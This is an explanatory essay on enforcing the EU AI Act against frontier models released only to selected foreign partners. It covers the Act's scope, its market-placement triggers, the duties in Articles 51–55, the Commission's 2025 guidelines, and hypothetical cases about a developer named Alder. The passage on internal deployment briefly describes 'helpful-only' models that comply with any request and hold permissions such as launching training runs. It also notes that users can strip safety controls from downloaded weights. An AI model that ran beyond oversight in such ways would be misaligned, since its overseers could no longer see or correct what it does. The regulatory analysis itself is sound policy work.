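# Enforcing risk-based AI regulation when the most capable models are released first to selected partners abroad

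## Risk-based AI rules and the ways a model can be released

Under risk-based regulation, a company's duties grow with the risk that its product, or one use of the product, poses. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, is the first comprehensive law of this kind for artificial intelligence. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Recital 26* (2024), one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, states that the type and content of the rules should follow the intensity and scope of the risks. The maker of a spam filter therefore has almost no duties, while software that ranks job applicants will need a formal assessment before anyone may sell it.

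Most of the Act's duties on developers of powerful AI models begin when a model enters the EU market. In 2026 the most capable models went first to selected organisations, most of them American, and for some weeks a US order barred foreign nationals from using two of the models. European regulators faced models that could affect people in Europe but that few people there could use. Regulators' options in that position depend on how the Act classifies AI and how the developer releases the model.

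### The layers of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products.

| Layer | What falls in it | Duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nine uses, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, and generating sexual images of people without their consent | A ban, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025; for the sexual images, 2 December 2026 |
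| High-risk systems | Safety components of regulated products; systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring or border control | Risk management, logs, human oversight, an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027; for regulated products, 2 August 2028 |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling the content | 2 August 2026 |
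| Minimal-risk systems | Everything else | None specific to the layer | – |
| GPAI models | Models of significant generality | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
| GPAI models with systemic risk | Models on a level with the most advanced | The same, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |

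The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the original law's dates for high-risk systems in July 2026, after technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had fallen behind schedule. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the new dates in its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

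A system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. The same text-generating software is high-risk if its maker sells it for screening job applicants but minimal-risk if sold for tidying meeting notes. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system for one of the listed high-risk uses can be exempted if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles people. The European Commission still cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems are minimal-risk.

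A model is the trained core of an AI system, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. It becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model and the system often have different makers. A firm that builds a CV-screening tool on another company's model is responsible for the tool, while the model's provider remains responsible for the duties that apply to the model. The provider is the company that developed the model, or had it developed, and placed it on the market under its own name. In *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, a lawyer's article from May 2026, Kuśmierz compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a jet engine, which can go into many machines, civilian and military, and can be dangerous before anyone knows which machine it will power.

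A model with many uses can't be classified by its purpose, so the Act classifies it by capability, using the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model that can generate language, or make images or video from text, counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, a hundred times as many. Neither threshold is final. A provider can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk. However, a provider usually can't avoid that classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that safeguards may make the risk acceptable but don't remove it. By that reasoning,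 a model released only to trusted partners still has systemic risk.

Legislators added general-purpose models to the Act during the negotiations. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the addition inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. The criticism has some merit, since a count of training operations measures what went into a model and is at best a rough guide to the probability or severity of harm. But a regulator that waited to learn every use of a model built into thousands of products would act too late. The Commission can also add or remove individual models, which makes the count a less crude test than it looks.

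### From internal use to downloadable weights

Regulators need more than two categories, open and closed, to describe how a model is released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for their developers to control. A developer can also stage a release, giving a model to successively wider groups over time. In 2019, OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. For a law tied to a territory, the user's country or nationality also matters, but Solaiman's scale does not single it out.

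The most closed form of release is internal deployment, in which a model is used only within the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes developers whose models write company code and help to design the next model. Some of these are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and some have permissions that no customer would get, such as launching training runs. No customers report faults and no outside researchers test the model, so a regulator learns little beyond what the company discloses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internally deployed systems as the least transparent to the AI research community. The people at risk include users whose behavioural data the company analyses, anyone whom an insider might target with the system, and later users of models that the internal one helped to build.

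In a partner-only release, the developer supplies the model to selected outside organisations and not to the public. The American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, this way in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. A regulator can see that such a model exists and read what the developer and its partners publish, but cannot simply open an account. Few people can misuse the model, but many could suffer if one of them did or if a password leaked. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their credentials. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

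A jurisdictionally restricted release excludes users by country or nationality, by the developer's choice or on a government's order. It can overlap with the other forms of release, since a model may be on general sale in one country and unavailable in another, or open only to partners in one country. Anthropic, for example, reports on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that it restored access to the earlier Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the US government approved. The regulator of an excluded country can read foreign test results and the foreign press but has no local users to hear from. The people it is supposed to protect are still exposed, because someone with access to the model can attack a hospital network abroad as easily as one at home. They also lose any defensive use they could have made of the model.

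Most people know AI models through public hosted services. The model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API). A regulator can test it as any customer would, and users, researchers and journalists supply evidence that the company does not control. The developer can log use, limit its rate and cut off abusers. Outside testers still see mainly inputs and outputs, sometimes through filters that change how the underlying model appears. Misuse also grows with the audience. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an easy interface also helps malicious people with little technical skill.

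When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves the term "fully open" for releases that also make the source code and training data public. A regulator can examine downloadable weights more thoroughly than a hosted model, and without the developer's permission, but it can see almost nothing of what people do with them. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safety controls. Hardware requirements put some limit on who can run a large model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, then a leading open model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total. A well-funded criminal group could buy or rent the chips.

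A closed release stays closed only as long as the developer keeps the model's weights secure. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

### Why developers hold models back

Developers restrict releases for safety and for commercial advantage, and outsiders often cannot tell which mattered more. The safety argument is largely that a restricted release gives the developer time to find problems and can be reversed. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes releasing a model first to a few selected users of a hosted service, so that the developer can update or shut down every instance if a problem appears, and a flaw does less harm than it would after a wide release.

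Developers also have reason to limit early access to models that can find and exploit software flaws, since defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic gave this reason for Project Glasswing. The time defenders have may be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the same report, OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and government and corporate partners.

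But withholding weights or training details also protects a company's intellectual property and its lead over competitors. Kuśmierz writes that, until recently, restricted access was typically a commercial strategy in which companies offered their more advanced models as premium products to paying users or strategic clients. A partner programme can serve both safety and commercial aims, so evidence of a real safety motive does not rule out a commercial one. Solaiman worries that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, which then decide who benefits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes one answer, which is to have regulators instead of developers administer the tiers of access.

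### Duties at market entry, risks before and beyond it

In *Recital 110* of the AI Act, the EU's legislators accepted that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle and that release and distribution strategies influence them. Yet most duties on GPAI models begin with market entry, roughly the first commercial supply in the EU, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before that point. How a developer releases a model therefore affects both the risk to the public and the date from which the law binds the developer.

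A model can cause harm before that date. Thieves can steal a model while only its developer is using it, and a criminal can use a model sold only in America to attack a European bank.

Some obligations under the EU AI Act can apply before a model is released. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. *Recital 114* (European Commission online edition) also calls for evaluations before a model is first placed on the market, and the Commission counts some internal use as placing it on the market. It is much less clear how far these rules bind a developer with no plans to sell in the EU.

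Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product law, which is designed for products that are developed before they are deployed and cause harm through outside use. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and with medicines, whose makers must submit detailed trial protocols to the US regulator before testing. Still, the market trigger avoids regulating research and gives the EU an obvious basis for binding foreign companies that do business in Europe. The basis for binding those that don't is far weaker.

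The burden falls on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of GPAI models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply to providers, and under the Act a company becomes a model's provider by placing the model on the market.

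### Events from 2024 to December 2026

The dates of the Act's first stages come from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The dates of the American laws and bills come from Kwon and Casper and, for the FRONTIER Act, from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The September entry comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

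- **12 July 2024:** The EU publishes the AI Act in its Official Journal.
- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force.
- **2 February 2025:** The first prohibitions begin to apply.
- **10 July 2025:** The Code of Practice appears, a voluntary code by which providers can show that they meet the duties on GPAI models.
- **18 July 2025:** The Commission publishes guidelines on the scope of those duties.
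- **2 August 2025:** The duties on GPAI models begin to apply.
- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI, and members of Congress introduce the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.
- **December 2025:** New York enacts the RAISE Act, its own law on advanced AI.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.
- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and keeps Mythos 5 for vetted partners.
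- **June 2026:** A US order bars foreign nationals from two models.
- **8 July 2026:** The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- **23 July 2026:** Members of the US House introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight and independent evaluation of advanced AI.
- **2 August 2026:** The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over GPAI models.
- **1 September 2026:** Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is on general release, while Mythos 5.1 remains limited to vetted partners.
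- **October to December 2026:** Incidents during the testing of models come under scrutiny, and the first dispute arises over the Act's reach abroad.

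## The 2024 text of the AI Act and what triggers its duties

The AI Act applies to a foreign developer of a general-purpose model mainly when the model enters the EU market. Whether a company in California has any obligations to the AI Office therefore depends on a few clauses in Articles 2 and 3. Legislators took much of the wording of these clauses from older EU laws on physical products, and it fits a hosted model imperfectly.

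The 2024 definitions of provider, market placement and GPAI model are still the law in December 2026, as are Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties for GPAI models. The European Union's Digital Omnibus left them unchanged, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to the clause on foreign providers either. The Omnibus did rewrite the parts of Article 2 on regulated products and data protection. In Article 3, it changed the definition of a safety component and added definitions of smaller companies.

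### Whom the Act covers

Article 2(1) lists the people and companies to which the Act applies. Three of its points, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, could matter to a developer outside the EU:

- Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, and providers that place GPAI models on the market there. It applies wherever the provider has its seat.
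- Point (b) covers deployers of AI systems in the Union. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for private purposes.
- Point (c) covers providers and deployers of AI systems in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

General-purpose models appear only in point (a), and they come under the Act only when their provider places them on the EU market. An AI system can also come under the Act if someone puts it into service in the EU or if its output is used there.

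Under Recital 21, the Act treats European and foreign providers the same. Even a laboratory in Paris would not place a model on the EU market by supplying it only to customers in the United States.

The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of that provision, build on one another:

- Placing on the market is the first making available of a system or model on the Union market.
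- Making available is supply for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.
- Putting into service happens when a deployer receives an AI system to use for the first time, or when a company supplies one "for own use in the Union". The definition does not mention models.
- The provider of a model must have placed it on the market. For a system, putting it into service is enough.
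- The definition of a GPAI model leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Under these definitions, a single customer in the EU is enough for a model to enter the market, because the text contains no minimum number of users. Supplying the model for free also counts if the developer does so as part of its business.

They also make a company's legal status depend on what it does with the model. On a literal reading, a developer that has trained a powerful model but has not supplied it to anyone is not yet a provider. The model also isn't a GPAI model under the Act while it is still in research. This makes it hard to apply the duties that are supposed to begin early.

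### A concept from product law

"Placing on the market" is a standard term of EU product law. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, traces the same idea of supply through the EU's general product regulations of 2008 and 2019 and its 2017 regulation on medical devices. The Commission explains the term in its handbook on product rules, the *Blue Guide* (2022). The guide doesn't bind the courts, but lawyers use it because the Act defines neither "supply" nor "commercial activity". In the guide, commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context. A non-profit can meet that test, depending on how regularly it supplies the product and with what intentions.

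The *Blue Guide* is fairly clear that supplying a product counts as supply on the Union market only if the product is meant for end use there. Goods made in Europe for export are not on that market, and neither is a camera that a tourist buys in New York and brings home to Europe for personal use. By the same reasoning, a US developer that supplies a model to a US bank for use in the United States has not placed it on the EU market. This holds even if the bank has European depositors whom misuse of the model could harm, because the test is where the product is meant to be used.

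The handbook also leaves out prototypes, which are pre-production units that a manufacturer hands over for testing before manufacture is complete. A developer might argue that a "preview" model is a prototype even when a tester is in Berlin. The argument is weak if the partners pay for access or use the model to repair live software, because they are using a working product for its purpose. It is stronger if a testing firm gets an unfinished version for two weeks, reports the faults and then loses access. The Act has its own exclusions for research and testing, but lawyers dispute their scope.

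Product law fits software less well in other respects. A manufacturer places each item on the market separately and normally hands over ownership or possession, but the user of a hosted model gets neither. Recital 97, in the Council of the EU's text of the Act, deals with this by listing ways to place a model on the market: software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies. The rules still partly depend on units. Under the Digital Omnibus, the date the first unit of a high-risk system entered the market determines whether later units of the same type get the transition period. That rule covers systems, not models, but it supports the view that supplying one European customer is enough to place a model on the market.

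An API on the open internet raises a further problem because anyone can reach it from anywhere. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation treats a product offered online as made available in the EU if the seller targets users there. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, so it is only an analogy for models. Still, a developer that blocks European sign-ups and sells only to US customers has good evidence that it is not supplying the EU, even if a few people get round the block.

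### Output used in the Union

Point (c) of Article 2(1) covers only AI systems, so it does not apply to a model that stays abroad, even if the model's effects reach Europe. Legislators named models in point (a) but not in point (c). Freshfields, a law firm, draws the same distinction, applying the output test in point (c) to AI systems and the market test in point (a) to both systems and models. It adds that importers and distributors have a role under the Act only for systems. A European company that brings in a foreign model is therefore not its importer under the Act.

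Some early summaries were unclear about what triggers the Act's duties. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), published that April, lists providers of "AI systems or models" whose output people use in the EU, and gives the presence of an affected person in the EU as a separate ground for applying the Act. Article 2(1) does mention affected persons, but as people who can hold rights under the Act, such as the right to complain to an authority. Their presence in the EU does not place duties on a foreign developer.

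According to Recital 22, the clause is meant for cases where an EU company contracts out work to a foreign company, which runs a system that would count as high-risk and sends back the results. For instance, a Spanish employer might have job applications ranked in India by software that nobody sells in Europe. Without the clause, the employer could avoid the Act by having the software run outside the EU. Recital 22 is narrower than the article, because it covers only output intended for use in the Union, not all output that ends up there.

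Point (c) might still cover a model's developer indirectly, because most large developers also provide AI systems, such as chat services or coding tools built on their models. Pistillo argues that point (c) could cover a company that develops and runs a system outside the EU to automate its own research, then shares the results with its staff in the EU, who use them.

Extending the Act's coverage from the system to the model is harder. The argument would have to rest on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. Under Recital 22, however, the output clause covers systems that are not placed on the market, put into service or used in the Union. A system covered only through its output therefore does not meet the condition in Recital 97, at least if that condition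 refers to the Union.

A lawyer arguing for the wider reading could reply that the definition of putting into service is ambiguous. The words "in the Union" may limit only a company's own use, so that supply to an American customer would also count. Point (c) itself gives this reading some support. It applies to foreign providers, and the definition of a provider requires them to have placed a system on the Union market or put it into service. If putting into service also had to happen in the EU, point (c) would cover hardly any provider that point (a) does not. Recital 97 also states broadly that GPAI models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

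I don't expect this to succeed for models unless a court gives heavy weight to the Act's purpose.

Point (a) still requires placement "in the Union", and since *Nilsson* (1998) the EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force of their own. The Act also provides for fines, which require a clear legal basis under EU law. The omission of models from point (c) may be a drafting accident, since the clause dates from the 2021 proposal and legislators added GPAI models later. But they added models to point (a) and left point (c) unchanged, which makes it difficult for a court to read models into point (c).

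Even a successful argument under point (c) might achieve little, because the clause triggers the rules for AI systems, and most of those depend on how the system is used. A tool that finds flaws in software is not normally high-risk. Its provider would have to comply with the prohibitions and support its staff's AI literacy, but would not have to evaluate the underlying model or report on it.

### The duties in Articles 51 to 55

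The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities or a Commission decision, regardless of where the model is on sale. The article itself imposes no duties, so a model can fit the description of systemic risk while its developer has no duties under the Act.

Article 53 places four duties on every provider of a GPAI model, except that providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* and activeMind.legal reproduce the article's wording. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises them.

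| Article | What the provider must do | When the duty can begin |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Notify the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk condition, or will meet it | Within two weeks of knowing, possibly before training |
| 53 | Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Market placement |
| 53 | Inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits | Market placement |
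| 53 | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Market placement |
| 53 | Publish a summary of the training content | Market placement |
| 54 | If based outside the EU, appoint a representative there | Before market placement |
| 55 | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Before first market placement |
| 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level | During development, if the model is bound for the EU |
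| 55 | Record and report serious incidents | Possibly during development |
| 55 | Protect the model and its hardware against attack | Possibly during development |

The duties in Article 53 apply only when a provider places a model on the EU market, but the provider can hardly meet them without earlier work, because it cannot document a training process it never recorded. Under Recital 106, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. Legislators were thus willing to regulate what a company does in another country, but only if it places the model on the EU market.

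Article 55 is less clear about when its duties begin. It covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Providers must evaluate a model before placing it on the market, using their own staff or outside testers, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). Recital 115 mentions cybersecurity throughout a model's lifecycle and incidents caused by its development. Yet under Recital 97, the obligations for GPAI models apply once the models are on the market.

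These recitals are compatible if market placement determines whether the duties exist and the lifecycle wording determines how far back they apply. Under this reading, a provider that starts selling an untested model in the EU is in breach from the first day because it should have tested the model earlier, while a developer that never enters the EU market has no such duty. The practical weakness of this reading is that the AI Office may learn only at launch that a company skipped work it should have done months before.

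### Notification before the model exists

Of the Act's duties, notification comes closest to applying whether or not a model is on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week limit runs from the day the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to Recital 112, this is because training a large model takes planning, and developers reserve the computing power in advance.

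A provider that disputes the classification must send its arguments with the notification, and if the Commission rejects them, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or act after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

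It is uncertain whether a developer with no plans for Europe must notify. Article 52 contains no reference to the market, and early warning would be most useful for the models that Europeans cannot test. The European Commission writes on its AI Act help desk that providers must notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". That would be consistent with a duty that begins in development and depends on nothing else.

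The case against is stronger. Article 52 addresses the "relevant provider", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the Union market. Article 2 limits the whole Act in the same way. According to Recital 112, notification helps the AI Office anticipate the placing of such models on the market, which presupposes that someone intends to place them there. The Commission's answer also uses "providers", so it leaves the question open.

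A sensible reading treats a developer as a provider from the time it intends to sell the model in the EU. Without a reading like this, the clause requiring notification within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold would have almost no effect, because few companies sell a model before they know how much computing power it will take. But intentions are hard to prove, and the Act has no rule for a developer that trains a model for the American market and later decides to sell it in the EU. The two weeks probably start with that decision, because the developer has no duty to notify before then.

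Designation doesn't remove the difficulty. One of the criteria in Annex XIII is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A model released only to American partners has no such users, though the Commission can rely on other criteria, such as computing power and test results. Even if the Commission could designate such a model and add it to its public list, Articles 53 and 55 would still bind only a provider, so no company would have a duty to answer for the model.

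### The authorised representative

A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the Union by written mandate before it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model enters the market and gives the AI Office information on request.

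The AI Office can address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. This gives the regulator a contact within the EU even when the provider's staff and servers are all in another country. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model has systemic risk. The duty to appoint one applies only to a provider that is about to enter the market, so it does not cover a model that stays abroad. If a model is released only to partners in America, the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact.

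### A model for twelve American firms

Suppose a US developer, Alder, approves a training run on 1 March and reserves the hardware. The run starts on 1 April and lasts 100 days, using a steady 3 × 10^24 operations a day. The total, 3 × 10^26, is thirty times the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The model passes that threshold on 4 April, with about 97% of the training still to come. On 1 September, Alder gives twelve US firms access through an API on American servers. The contracts allow use only by staff in the United States, and Alder has no European office, customers or sales plans.

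The model is well above the threshold, but the duties in Articles 53, 54 and 55 do not apply because Alder has not supplied it on the EU market. Under EU law, Alder does not have to appoint a European representative, evaluate the model, secure its weights or report an incident. This would still be true if its partners were twelve thousand American firms.

It is unclear whether Alder has to notify, though the better view is that it doesn't while it has no plans for Europe. If Article 52 did apply, Alder would have to notify by 15 March, 17 days before training began, because it knew on 1 March how much computing power it would use. Waiting until the model passed the threshold would move the deadline to 18 April, but the article doesn't allow a developer to wait once it knows the model will pass.

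The partners' work could raise the question of where output is used. One partner, a software company in Texas, might use Alder's coding tool to repair a program that German hospitals run. If its engineers only read the tool's reports, they use the output in Texas. But if the tool writes the new code, that code runs in Germany, and the tool's output is arguably used in the Union. Point (c) might then cover the Texan company as a deployer and Alder as the provider of the tool. As the Act is worded, point (c) would not give Alder any duties for the model.

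Small changes in the facts matter more:

- A partner has an office in Dublin, and Alder's contract lets the engineers there log in. Alder is then probably supplying the model for use on the Union market, and its duties as a provider begin. The partner is also a deployer in the Union under point (b). If the contract forbids such use and the engineers log in anyway, Alder has a good argument that it supplied nothing in the EU.
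- A partner builds the model into its own product and sells the product in France. The partner is the provider of that system. Whether Alder has placed the model on the market is unclear from the Act alone, because Recital 97 deals with a company that builds its own model into its own system. The Commission took up such cases in its guidelines of July 2025.
- Alder uses the model itself to run a service for European customers. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk, and how far the Act covers internal use is in dispute.
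- Alder plans from the start to sell in the EU the following January. It should then notify by 15 March, evaluate the model before the launch and appoint a representative in time, even though only American firms have access in the autumn.
- Alder adds a thirteenth partner, in Munich, on a free commercial trial. It has now placed the model on the EU market. It must already have a representative and a completed evaluation on the day it opens the account, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply from then on.

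## July 2025: the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice

In July 2025, shortly before the duties on GPAI models began to apply, two documents filled some gaps in the Act's wording. The Code of Practice of 10 July sets out how a provider can comply. The guidelines of 18 July cover which companies the duties apply to, including in cases where a model reaches Europe inside another company's product.

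The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them is relying on winning in court. The Commission formally adopted them in November 2025 as communication C(2025) 7719, with slightly different paragraph numbers.

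### One model, from pre-training to the last update

Under paragraph 22 of the November text (23 in July), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which the developer trains the model on a very large amount of data to build its general abilities. Smaller experimental runs sometimes come first. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do, belongs to the same lifecycle, even if the model is already on sale. Fine-tuning a model for medical questions or adding safeguards therefore doesn't create a new model.

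A provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. This fits the reading that the duties exist only if the model is placed on the market, but then also cover earlier stages of its lifecycle. The Commission did not clearly extend the duties to developers with no plans for the European market. In its transitional rules, the Commission expects early notification from providers that train a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". Both passages suggest that the duty to notify depends on an intention to sell in the EU.

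For a developer with that intention, the rules are now fairly exact. It must estimate its computing power before the large run starts, and if the estimate is above the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%. Alder, the imaginary US developer, expects to use 3 × 10^26 operations. Even if that estimate were 30% too high, its model would be at more than 20 times the threshold.

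The lifecycle rule has a larger effect on developers that offer different versions in different places. Suppose Alder sells European customers a version that refuses to write attack code, and gives its twelve American partners a version without that restriction. If both came from the same pre-training run, the Commission considers them one model, which is on the EU market. Alder's risk assessment would then have to cover the unrestricted version, even though nobody in Europe can use it. If Alder had trained two models from scratch, selling one would create no duties for the other.

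The guidelines don't settle whether distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, produces a separate model. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under its broad concept of a model, the two could count as one. Yet its annex on counting computing power lets a provider leave out the computing power used to train the larger model, though not that used to generate private training data. A developer could argue from this that the small model it sells in Europe is separate from the large one it keeps in America.

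Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extension covers a model's whole lifecycle up to that date, so a provider can keep updating an old model without losing the extension.

### How a model enters the market

Recital 97 lists four ways of placing a model on the market. The European Commission adds cloud services, copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure, chatbots, mobile apps and certain uses inside the developer's company. Those internal uses soon became the subject of a separate dispute.

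None of these examples requires the model to be available to the public, so installing it on one Frankfurt bank's servers under a confidentiality agreement is enough.

A developer that uploads its model to a repository run by another company remains the provider.

### A model that arrives inside a customer's product

Paragraphs 53 to 56 of the November text cover models that a company builds into an AI system. They repeat Recital 97's rule for a developer that sells its own model inside its own system. A developer that supplies its model to another company on the Union market is the provider of the model, and the customer may become the provider of a system.

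Paragraph 56 (58 and 59 in July) deals with a model supplied only abroad. It works in these steps:

1. A developer first makes a model available to a customer outside the Union market.
2. The customer builds the model into an AI system.
3. The customer places that system on the Union market or puts it into service in the Union.
4. From then on, the model also counts as placed on the Union market.
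5. The developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must extend to building the model into systems intended for the Union.
6. If the developer has excluded the Union in this way, the customer is the model's provider.

An exclusion therefore moves the duties to another company, but the model stays on the EU market. The European Commission says it aims to ensure that all GPAI models used in the Union comply with the Act. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text addresses this case.

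The Act supports the rule for developers better than the rule for customers. The Act's definition requires supply for distribution on the Union market, and a developer that sells a model to an American firm with no limit on resale has arguably met that requirement, unless it has excluded Europe. A customer that only bought access does not meet the further requirement that a provider must have developed the model or had it developed.

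The customer rule is also hard to reconcile with how the guidelines treat companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then its documentation duties cover only the modification. It is odd that a company that changes nothing should be responsible for the whole model. A customer that the Commission fined under the customer rule would have a serious argument in court.

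The Commission also did not specify what form an exclusion must take. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes this and suggests it may benefit developers that want to release models region by region, because of customer demand or to avoid the duties. An express contract term should be enough, but an announcement that a model is "available in the United States" probably isn't, because it leaves open what American customers may sell abroad.

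### A security product sold in Germany

Suppose one of Alder's partners is Birch, a security company in Virginia. Birch builds Alder's model into a program that scans software for flaws, and on 1 December it sells the first subscription to a manufacturer in Stuttgart. Alder's model enters the Union market that day, and the contract between Alder and Birch determines who is responsible for it.

| Alder's contract with Birch | Provider of the model from 1 December |
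|---|---|
| Sets no limit on where Birch sells its products | Alder |
| Lets only staff in the United States use the model | Probably Alder, because the term limits who logs in, not where Birch sells |
| Forbids distribution and use of the model in the EU, including inside products | Birch |
| Contains the same ban, but Alder knows of the German sales and keeps taking a share of the revenue | Unclear, because Alder's conduct contradicts the ban |

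If the contract sets no limit, Alder is in breach from the first day, because it should already have appointed a representative and evaluated the model. Paragraph 56 has no exception for a developer that didn't know what its customer was planning. Limiting use to American staff, as Alder's contracts do, is not a safe substitute for a ban. An American developer that wants to stay outside the Act should write the ban into every partner contract and check that partners respect it.

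If the contract excludes the EU, Birch takes on duties it can hardly perform. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen, test a model it can reach only through an API, and secure weights stored on Alder's servers. Without Alder's help, Birch's only realistic course is to withdraw the product from Europe. The AI Office could question Birch, but Birch would know little about the model.

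Whether the model has been placed on the EU market also depends on how Birch uses it. Its engineers might use it in Virginia to find flaws in an ordinary firewall program, which Birch then sells in Germany after fixing the flaws. The firewall doesn't contain the model, so paragraph 56 does not apply and nobody has placed the model on the EU market. Companies that use a partner-only model to repair their own software, as in Project Glasswing, are largely in this position. European customers benefit from the repairs, but the AI Office gains no authority over the model.

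### Meta's Llama licences

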